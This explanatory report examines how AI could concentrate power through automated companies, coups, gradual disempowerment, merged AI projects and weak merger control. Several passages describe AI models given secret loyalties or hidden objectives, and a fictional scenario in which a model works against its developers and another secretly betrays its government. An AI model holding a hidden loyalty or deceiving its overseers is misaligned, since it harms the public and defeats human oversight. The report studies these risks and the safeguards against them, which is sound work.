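Companies could lose this check without anybody planning a takeover. AI workers may cost less than human engineers, and people who insist on reviewing everything slow the work down, so a company that relies on human engineers may fall behind. Managers might keep their staff but stop giving them anything important to do. Boards, auditors and journalists would then learn less too, because they often depend on employees to find out what is going on.

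An automated company might also be easier to seize. Microsoft needed Inflection's staff to agree to move, but a government or rival taking over an automated company would need only its models, its chips and a way to give the AIs orders. Hostile takeovers could then become practical in cases where, today, they would drive away the people who make the company valuable. It is also easier to bribe or threaten one executive than a team of hundreds.

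Automation doesn't have to weaken oversight. A company could use cheap AI labour to audit itself, or train its AIs to refuse illegal orders and report them. But the executives these AIs are supposed to restrain may also decide how the AIs are trained.

### Taking over a government

Coups sometimes succeed with very few soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, according to research that Hadshar cites. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains such cases by treating a coup as a coordination game, which the plotters win if they keep everyone else from organising to stop them.

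Coup plotters still need some soldiers to join them and the rest to stand aside. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professional soldiers would be more likely to object to. The Decoder reports that his main concern about such weapons is that there may be too few "fingers on the button".

Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In her article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes three ways to gain control of military AI. A head of state could insist on systems that are loyal to one person instead of the law. A developer's executives could give their models a secret loyalty, which the models might pass on to later generations. A country or company with far better hackers could also take over other people's systems. Researchers have already trained models with hidden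 objectives, though these have been basic and easy to detect. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030.

A head of state who already commands the armed forces could attempt such a coup without absorbing any rivals. Absorption would matter if it reduced the number of companies that supply the forces. Suppose three developers each run a third of a country's military AI. An executive who secretly controlled one developer's systems would still face the other two-thirds. If the three merged, one executive might be able to gain secret control of all the country's military AI.

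Controlling one government also falls far short of controlling the world. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, but French troops restored him within days. Plotters who seized a country with a large lead in AI would be harder to dislodge but would still face foreign powers with nuclear weapons. Speakers on a November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. One of the speakers, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

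### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Most people could also lose power without a coup or even a dominant organisation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people to function. Citizens pay taxes, staff the offices and fill the army, and even a dictator needs human police, who might change sides. If AI filled these roles, a government would have much less selfish reason to keep people educated, healthy and content. This could happen without anyone intending it, because competition pushes companies and states to replace people.

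Suppose a government spends 10 on schools and hospitals, and people would produce half as much without them. If people produce 80 and pay 30 per cent of it in tax, closing the schools and hospitals would save the government 10 but lose it 12 in tax, so even a selfish government would keep them open. If AI takes over so much work that people produce only 20, closing them would save 10 and lose only 3. If the AI sector grew but people still produced 80, the government would close them only if it could earn more than 12 by spending the 10 on something else, such as chips.

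Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as a precedent. Their governments live on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on their citizens. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and people who pay no tax take less part in politics. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but can vote. So established institutions can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But people still run the courts, the tax offices and the army in all these cases, so they don't show what would happen if AI did that work as well.

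Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, doubted that a country like the United States would take away political rights that people had spent decades winning. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote. She imagined parties using biased AI run by large technology companies to pick candidates who approve of those companies. Voters without jobs would elect whoever offered the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment and shaped what people believed.

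Gradual disempowerment is a catastrophic concentration of power only if some person or small group ends up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues also consider outcomes in which only AI systems, and no people, have influence. Either outcome could happen without mergers, but mergers could make the process harder to reverse. A government that depends on several AI companies for most of its revenue can play them off against each other, which it can't do once they have merged.

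### Why it might outlast earlier tyrannies

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian regimes had not lasted longer. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less oppressive after less committed leaders succeeded Stalin and Mao. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country was left. These are guesses, but they show how much he thought the risk depended on whether a regime had outside rivals.

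AI might remove several of the things that have ended or softened tyrannies.

| What has ended or softened tyrannies | Example | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | Nazi Germany, 1945 | No rivals remain, or they have made permanent deals |
| The leader's death | The Soviet Union after Stalin | AI keeps pursuing the dead leader's aims |
| Strikes and uprisings | Iran under the Shah, 1979 | The regime needs no human workers or soldiers |
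| Betrayal by insiders | Mussolini's Italy, 1943 | Loyal AI replaces generals and officials |

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could preserve a detailed statement of someone's aims without error, and that institutions run by AI could pursue those aims for millions of years. Hadshar told Qureshi that AI might also be able to enforce agreements forever, though she is not sure this is technically possible. Several rulers could then divide the world between them without the usual commitment problem, so a tyranny could last without one ruler defeating all the others.

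A ruler's aims may be easier to preserve than the ruler's power. But the ruler would have to trust AIs to interpret those aims correctly in situations nobody had foreseen, and no test could cover centuries of such situations in advance.

If a ruler could never lose power, nobody could stop them from being cruel. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and lost power only when Vietnam invaded. A ruler who could never lose power might still treat people well, because AI could make everyone rich and, as Hadshar acknowledges, a completely secure ruler has less reason to silence critics.

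### Reasons for doubt

When a company confronts a capable state, the state usually wins. American courts broke up Standard Oil. In 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, and a state-owned competitor ended up with most of his oil company, Yukos. AI developers are also still small compared with the world economy. Anthropic's annual revenue of about $68 billion is roughly 0.06 per cent of the world's annual output of $110 trillion. Governments may well take control of the leading developers long before any developer could take control of a government. Power could still become catastrophically concentrated, however, if the government itself escaped all checks.

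The East India Company is the best-known example of a company that became a ruler. A royal charter gave it a monopoly on England's trade with Asia in 1600, and it later built up an army. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal with a few thousand soldiers, after secretly promising the throne to his general, Mir Jafar. In 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It later absorbed other Indian states, often through treaties that made their rulers pay for Company troops and give up an independent foreign policy. The Company's subjects had no vote and no peaceful way to remove it. It kept collecting taxes in Bengal during a famine in 1770, when at least a million people died.

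But the Company remained subject to the British state. Parliament began to regulate its rule in 1773, when the Company needed a government loan to survive, and later ended its trading monopolies. Most of the Company's soldiers were Indian, and in 1857 much of its Bengal army mutinied. Britain put down the rebellion and took over the government of India the next year. The Company's history shows that market dominance can lead to political rule, at least for a company with its own army and weak or divided states to conquer. The Company lost its position because its soldiers could rebel and a stronger state could overrule it. An AI company with loyal automated soldiers would not have to fear a mutiny, and if it also controlled its home government, no higher authority could overrule it.

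Nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most politicians, generals and billionaires, and the owners of every AI company except the winner, so they have the motive and the means to resist. Hadshar accepts this, but told Qureshi that she would not bet on people suddenly becoming sensible once they saw the danger. History partly supports her, since threatened states often recognised a rising power too late or left the fighting to others. People inside one country can at least use its courts, elections and newspapers to organise, while these still work.

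Companies, officials and generals who seized power together might also fall out, because they would have less reason to cooperate once they had beaten everyone else. A single person with an AI workforce could do without such partners, but would have to trust the AI completely. Hadshar thinks fear that the AI might turn on them could deter some people from trying. AI progress may also be too slow, or too evenly spread, for anyone to get far enough ahead. In a survey she cites, the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of machines matching humans.

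A dominant organisation is less likely to meet all four requirements than to meet any one of them. If it had a 50 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, given that it had met the earlier ones, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of meeting all four. If each chance were 80 per cent, the overall chance would be about 41 per cent. The higher figure is not absurd, because control of the best AI would make every later requirement easier to meet. A head of state could also skip some of the requirements, so the chance that anyone gains such power is higher than the chance that a dominant company does.

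## Would one leading AI project be safer than several?

Some people in the AI industry have considered merging its leading developers to make AI safer. In October 2026 Sam Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways in which the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might end. In one, which he called the "Demis plan" after Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the main developers would merge into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), developers without competitors would have no reason to rush out powerful systems before checking them properly. In another, one company would get so far ahead that it could cut off everyone else's supply of chips. Altman called this second outcome "terrible", though the merger would also leave a single leading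 developer.

### The case for merging

Rival states can end up in an arms race that none of them wants, because each fears falling behind. Bostrom argues that a singleton could stop such races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could also prevent a rush to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared. A singleton set up in advance might also distribute the benefits of a new technology more fairly than a small group that suddenly gained a decisive lead.

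AI developers have a smaller version of this problem. Suppose the leading developer is two months ahead of an American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it stops for more than two months to fix a safety problem, the American rival overtakes it. If the two American companies merge, the combined project can stop for up to eight months, and pooling their compute might lengthen the lead further.

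A merger also leaves fewer places to guard. If each of five projects has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent. For a single project with the same security, it is 10 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to accidents, if one project's mistake could harm the whole world.

### When nobody outside can put things right

The arithmetic favours several projects if the others could contain one project's mistake. If a disaster happened only when all five failed, the chance would be 0.001 per cent. (In practice it would be higher, because developers copy one another's methods and so make some of the same mistakes.)

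Bostrom's main argument against a singleton is that no outsider could correct its mistakes. When a country adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries overtake it, and its people can see that life is better elsewhere. Some emigrate, foreign inventions reach those who stay, and in extreme cases another state intervenes. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom suggests that a good one might keep a variety of societies within it as a precaution. Some singletons would also lose a lot to bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force could start a war.

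Great power may also change the people who hold it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object, refuse to help or leave. Someone who no longer needs anybody's cooperation can ignore them, and may come to feel justified in doing so. A project that everyone expects to become powerful will also attract people who want power, so its founders' good intentions are a poor guide to who will run it later. In April 2026 Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things" (quoted in Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

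### One Western project or several?

A merger of the American developers would not create a singleton, because China and other governments would remain independent. Davidson and Hadshar compare one Western AGI project with several. They assume all the serious Western projects are effectively American, and that the US government would have to be heavily involved in merging them or closing all but the leader.

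A merger would end the commercial race between these companies, although teams inside the new project might still compete. But regulation might slow that race without a merger. Competition also has some benefits for safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, and try to win customers who want safer products.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. With all the American compute, the project might extend its lead, giving it more time to pause. But it might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and a commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post thought it would probably be worse run than the best of several competing companies. China might respond by merging its own developers, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And if the US government had created the project to beat China, the government might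 find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money for security, but it would also be a more valuable target. In the earlier example, the merger would achieve nothing if stronger attacks raised the chance of theft from 10 to 41 per cent. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to keep models away from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would try harder. They also think the government could provide or require good security at several companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that American data centres rely on important components made in China, many of which an adversary could compromise. A merged project that bought the same components would have the same weakness.

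Davidson and Hadshar worry most about the concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose a secret loyalty in its models, and it would have less commercial reason to sell its best models to the public. It would probably also be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

The founders could limit the project to training models and testing their safety, and require it to let many companies adapt the models and sell access to them. They could also forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. However, a company with competitors must keep selling good models to survive, whereas a project without competitors would do so only because of a rule. Davidson and Hadshar have seen no plan that explains what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules.

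Their best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they call the question "very unclear". They say they could be wrong if regulators can't restrain the race between Western companies, if several companies can't be made secure, or if China couldn't speed up in response. They also put the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, lower than many other researchers do, and someone with a higher estimate might reach the opposite conclusion. They think how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects.

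High costs can reduce the number of AI projects without reducing it to one. Davidson and Hadshar therefore disagree with some people's view that the debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one project. Suppose it costs 100 to train an AGI and customers will pay 250 in total for its services. Two projects that split the market equally would earn 125 each and cover their costs, while three would earn about 83 each and lose money.

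### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter left the details to individual agreements, so OpenAI could help a rival without merging with it or giving it lasting control of OpenAI's staff or computers. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the rival's values were close enough to its own, and it would have a strong commercial reason to decide that they weren't.

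The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not include the promise. In it, OpenAI says only that it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late November 2026, OpenAI said that it wanted many developers to succeed and favoured shared safety standards. OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the promise, but the promise is not reliable.

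OpenAI proposed merging with its competitor Anthropic in November 2023, during the crisis over Altman's dismissal, but Amodei quickly declined, according to 24 Канал's *OpenAI спробувала злитися з конкурентною фірмою Anthropic на тлі кризи*. Although the two companies did similar work, Amodei had left OpenAI partly over safety.

### Coalitions and international projects

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested how a coalition of democracies could grow. They would first gain a lead in AI by securing their own supply of chips and restricting their adversaries' supply. They would then use that lead to strengthen their militaries, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported their strategy. As more countries joined, those outside would become more isolated, until even the coalition's main adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than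 continuing to compete.

Countries that joined early could probably demand better terms, while later ones would face the usual commitment problem. The plan also starts with a race, because the coalition needs a clear lead before it can offer or threaten much. That lead might provoke an attack.

An international project would try to include rivals from the start. In the version Altman described, developers would merge or pool their research in a consortium that supplied advanced models to the participating countries, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Altman reportedly preferred an international inspectorate, which would leave the developers separate, and said OpenAI would choose which plan to support within a year. The consortium plan carries Hassabis's name, but by August 2026 he too was arguing for an independent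 testing body instead, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026).

A national project might not slow AI development. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, as quoted in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Such a programme could end the race between American companies but make the race with China worse.

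### A merger in fiction

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a forced merger in detail. In the story, the American company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model is working against them. After a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts the model down and replaces it with a safer one that speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and DeepCent catches up.

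To protect OpenBrain, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over industry, to close the five next-largest American projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while DeepCent has 10 per cent. The heads of the closed projects agree in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. The extra compute lets OpenBrain regain the lead even though it is using safer methods.

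The merger leaves a committee of 10 to 20 people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Some of them fantasise about taking over. To protect themselves from one another, they let every member read all conversations with the AI and require the whole committee to approve any change to the AI's rules. They also decide that the AI will help both parties equally in a presidential election, partly because they fear that a whistleblower would expose any favouritism.

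The president uses the new lead to try to defeat China rather than make a deal. Eventually, the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty, and the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government in return for resources in space. So the merger gives the Americans time to make their AI safer, but China remains a danger until the AIs reach an agreement that people can't fully follow.

The scenario's writers preferred this ending to one in which OpenBrain keeps racing, but said it was not a recommendation. The scenario illustrates how a merger could work, but is not evidence that it would. By early 2026 they had noticed that several real companies were competing for the lead, and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only one month behind. With rivals so close, a company that slowed down alone would lose its lead sooner,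 which strengthens the case for merging. But it would also be less clear which company should absorb the others, and each could hold out for better terms.

### How dangerous is racing, and who would control the merged project?

The answer depends mostly on how much danger racing adds and how accountable the merged project would be. The table illustrates this with invented figures, adding the chance of a disaster from unsafe AI to the chance of a small group seizing power. The chance of a disaster is 5 per cent with a single project and higher with several, because they hurry. The chance of a small group seizing power is 3 per cent with several projects, 5 per cent with one accountable project and 15 per cent with one unaccountable project.

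| Chance of an AI disaster with several projects | Total risk with several | With one accountable project | With one unaccountable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 13% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 33% | 10% | 20% |

If racing between AI projects adds little danger, keeping several projects is safer than merging them, even if the merged project would be accountable. If racing is extremely dangerous, even an unaccountable merged project is safer. Between these extremes, a merger is worthwhile only if others can control the merged project.

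There is a little evidence about how much racing prevents caution. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were meeting similar standards. A developer can slow down on its own for a while, but the competitive disadvantage gives it a reason not to do so often. There is even less evidence about accountability, because the leading developers have not merged.

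Separate companies can still merge later, but a merged project that had become very powerful might refuse to be broken up. This is a reason to delay merging, unless racing is likely to cause a disaster before governments can arrange a merger.

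## What could limit absorption?

Stopping a merger is easier than undoing one, and American law has moved steadily towards acting early. The Sherman Act of 1890 let the government break up a monopoly such as Standard Oil, but gave it little power over the purchases that build one. In 1914 Congress added section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids a purchase if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". That section covered only shares, so a company could still buy a rival's assets until Congress closed the gap in 1950. Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, firms have had to notify the government of large purchases and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) describes this history as a series of loopholes that companies found and Congress closed.

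Section 7 is aimed at deals such as a leader's purchase of a newcomer that might have become a serious competitor, and the government need only show that harm is probable. The National Association of Attorneys General cites a case in which the Supreme Court allowed a coal merger because the acquired company had few uncommitted reserves, so its current sales overstated its future strength. A start-up's current sales can instead understate its future strength. In 2023 an appeals court accepted that companies still developing a cancer test could be competitors, though only one had begun to sell its test. But a regulator still has to argue about what a start-up would have become, and the case against Meta shows that this is much harder years after the deal.

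Merger law does nothing about a developer that overtakes its rivals by improving its own models, because it has bought nothing.

### When the staff leave and the company stays

In 2026 firms must report purchases above roughly $134 million, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq was worth about 150 times that, but the companies did not report it. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains why they thought they didn't have to. Such deals, called reverse acquihires, consist of little more than a non-exclusive licence and the hiring of staff. The FTC office that handles notifications has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, and firms don't have to report hiring people.

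The FTC also has a rule against arranging a deal to avoid notification. Canon paid about $6 billion for Toshiba's medical business while a specially created company held the voting shares, and Canon and Toshiba later paid a total of $5 million to settle a case under this rule. The law firm HSF Kramer argues that reverse acquihires are different because Canon always intended to complete an ordinary purchase, whereas Groq still runs a business and can license its designs to others.

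David Wong argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that skilled staff are an asset, so section 7 can apply when a large firm hires a start-up's core team. His reasoning, as the National Law Review summarises it, is that much of an AI start-up's value lies in its people and what they know. Fridman makes a related argument about notification. Regulators usually measure a deal by its tangible assets, yet in 2019 the intangible assets that companies acquired were worth nearly eight times as much. Fridman suggests looking at the sum paid, the number of staff who moved, and whether the buyer took over the start-up's old work. Microsoft's deal with Inflection would easily count under these tests. Google's deal with Windsurf is less clear, because most of the staff stayed with the product.

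The obvious objection to restricting acquihires is that engineers are free to change employers, and competition for staff raises their pay. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust* calls the concern about these deals misplaced, and a former FTC official quoted in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* thinks section 7 of the Clayton Act would be hard to apply. A rule limited to cases where most of a team moves at once and its old employer receives a large payment would not affect ordinary hiring.

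American officials have criticised these deals more than they have acted against them. In March 2026 the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). On the same day a White House adviser, Ryan Baasch, said that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now" (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*). The FTC opened an investigation of the Inflection deal in 2024 but had published no findings by May 2026. It can challenge a deal without being notified of it, but may then learn the details only after the team has moved. No court has yet decided whether hiring a team can count as buying an asset.

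### Merger control in late 2026

In February 2025 the FTC began requiring much more information from firms that notify it of a purchase. A federal judge in Texas struck down the new form a year later, in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The form would have cost companies an estimated $139.3 million, and the judge found no evidence that the old one had let illegal mergers through, according to FBT Gibbons' *HSR Process Reversion* (2026). The old form is back in use. The government's appeal is on hold until 31 December, and Mondaq's *HSR Update* (2026) reports that the FTC hopes to propose a replacement by then. Even the new form would not have caught reverse acquihires, because it did not change which deals firms must report.

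A change in who controls the FTC may matter more. The Supreme Court has ruled that a president can dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason, and only two remain, both Republicans, according to the National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. A company that won the president's favour could therefore hope to escape federal merger control.

Britain has gone furthest in treating a team as a business. The CMA claimed the power to review the Inflection deal, then cleared it. The EU is rewriting its merger guidelines for the first time in two decades, according to Mondaq, but the new version is still a draft. The European Commission has also taken the rare step of imposing temporary measures on Meta, in its first case about abuse of a dominant position in AI.

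Stricter merger control can have unwanted effects. When the Biden administration challenged more sales of start-ups, there was no increase in the number that listed on the stock market instead, according to *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025). Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has said that reverse acquihires became common partly in response to that administration's hostility to acquisitions. If he is right, stricter enforcement changed the form of absorption more than the amount.

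### Reducing dependence on suppliers

A cloud company can gain influence over a developer without buying it or hiring its staff. The FTC's staff studied this in a January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. In return for their money, the cloud companies got a share of the developers' revenue or profits, some rights to be consulted, and commitments that the developers would spend much of the investment on the cloud companies' services. The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for the developers to change supplier, leave other developers short of compute, and give the investors sensitive information. They did not propose new rules.

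Even a non-voting stake in a rival can weaken competition. In Cournot's model with two firms, each produces 0.333 and the price is 0.333. If the first firm receives a quarter of the second's profit, it loses less when a customer switches to the second, so it cuts its output to 0.273. The second raises its output to 0.364, and the price rises to 0.364. Microsoft is in a similar position, because it develops its own models and owns part of OpenAI.

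American law deals with control better than with this financial interest. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers minority stakes but exempts shares bought solely as an investment. Another section stops one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 but kept its shares. Only a limit on the stake itself would change the result in the example.

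Rules on cloud contracts would make it easier for a developer to refuse its supplier's demands. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a customer can leave a cloud provider at two months' notice, and from January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. But the Act does not clearly cancel a customer's promise to spend a minimum amount, which is the kind of promise that ties Anthropic to its suppliers.

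A third remedy would require cloud companies to offer compute to competing developers on the same terms as to their own laboratories. Congress did something similar for freight in 1903, when it strengthened the ban on the railroad rebates that had helped Standard Oil. No American law does this for compute. A rule on price alone would achieve little while chips are scarce, because the cloud company would still decide who has to wait.

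### Checks inside a dominant project

If one company or state project is already dominant, people inside it may be the only ones who can stop its leaders from abusing their power. Automation weakens this check, and there are several proposals for replacing it.

One way to limit absorption is to divide control. Suppose a project can change its AI's instructions only if three separate bodies agree, and a plotter has a 20 per cent chance of winning over each. The chance of winning over all three is 0.8 per cent. But if each body also wrongly rejects one sensible change in ten, 27 per cent of sensible changes fail. The protection also depends on the bodies being independent. A plotting chief executive who appoints all three may have a close to 100 per cent chance of winning them over.

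Protecting employees who report wrongdoing could also limit absorption. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing employees whose work involves safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic risk, which it defines mainly by deaths and financial damage. The law might not protect an engineer who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive, because the engineer's job might not be covered and the secret loyalty might not count as a catastrophic risk. Whistleblower laws also become less useful if few engineers remain to notice wrongdoing.

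Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, as a soldier or official might. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model to refuse such help to anyone, including Anthropic. This would work only if the model recognised such a request, which is difficult if a plotter divides the work into harmless-looking tasks. Whoever controls the training could also remove the refusal. An outside inspector would therefore have to confirm that the model in use is the one the developer tested, and that nobody has given it a hidden loyalty. Nobody has tested such a safeguard against a real attempt to take power.

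### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, provides for outside auditors. Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up.

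| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Controls on the models | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent unintended hacking |
| An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| An independent committee of the board | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports |

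The Accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The Accord was about two months old in early December 2026, so it is too early to judge how well it works.

The auditors will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The auditors might find a hidden loyalty while checking a model's alignment, but the Accord does not require them to look for attempts to gain political power. It also does not limit mergers, shareholdings or dependence on suppliers.

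### The dispute over slowing down together

The companies also agreed in the Accord to meet regularly to set safety standards. An agreement to slow down would go further, and it would be suspect under competition law because rivals would be agreeing to produce less. Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the companies could verify it.

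On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The same day, Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed with him about the pace, but Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's head of policy told reporters that the company had by then been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

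Six days later four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They claimed that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make the users' subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the users object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own.

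AI companies then asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would keep newcomers out as well as permission to work together. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues for structured safety talks instead.

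The two sides are partly discussing different things, because sharing a warning is legally quite different from agreeing on a pace. In 2014 the American competition agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for AI safety, but notes that it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the timing of their releases. The article also advises cooperating companies to keep making their own decisions, which they could not fully do under a joint slowdown.

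### Cooperation without a merger

In the earlier example, the leading developer could pause for two months on its own, or for eight if it merged with its American rival. If the two companies stayed separate but paused together, they would have six months before the best Chinese developer overtook the rival. An agreement could therefore achieve much of what a merger would, while leaving two companies that can check each other.

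| Approach | Can rivals share warnings? | Can they slow down together without merging? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbour | Yes | Only if the law expressly covers the pace of development |
| Government-led coordination | Yes | Yes, if the government sets or supervises the limits |
| Strict enforcement of current law | Yes, within limits | Probably not |

A safe harbour is a law that protects specified kinds of cooperation. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced such a bill in July 2026. The stated purpose of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) concerns "the sharing of artificial intelligence frontier model risks". Those risks include distillation, so the bill would also help the leaders protect their lead from Chinese developers who copy their models. A wider law could allow a joint pause, but it would not make companies keep to it, and each would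 gain by secretly carrying on. The American railroads' cartels broke down in this way when the courts would not enforce them. The companies would need a way to check one another's training, and the government would need to make sure they did not also agree on prices.

Under government-led coordination, officials could set the same limits for every developer and punish those who broke them, so companies would not need to trust one another. Small developers might also have more say than in private talks among the leaders. In a weaker version that already exists, a company describes its plan to the Justice Department and asks whether the department would challenge it, though a favourable answer would not prevent customers from suing. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of antitrust at the department, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Government-led coordination also gives the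 government more influence over every leading developer at once, which is dangerous if the government itself is trying to escape control.

Strict enforcement does most to stop leaders from using safety as an excuse to restrain competition. They may still warn one another about threats, though Lawfare argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter cautious companies. The companies' talks in September show that it does not deter them entirely. Enforcement against agreements could also encourage absorption if merger control remained weak, as seems to have happened with the American railroads in the 1890s. If the law forbids two AI developers to agree to a pause but allows one to hire the other's staff, it again favours the deal that leaves only one of them in charge.
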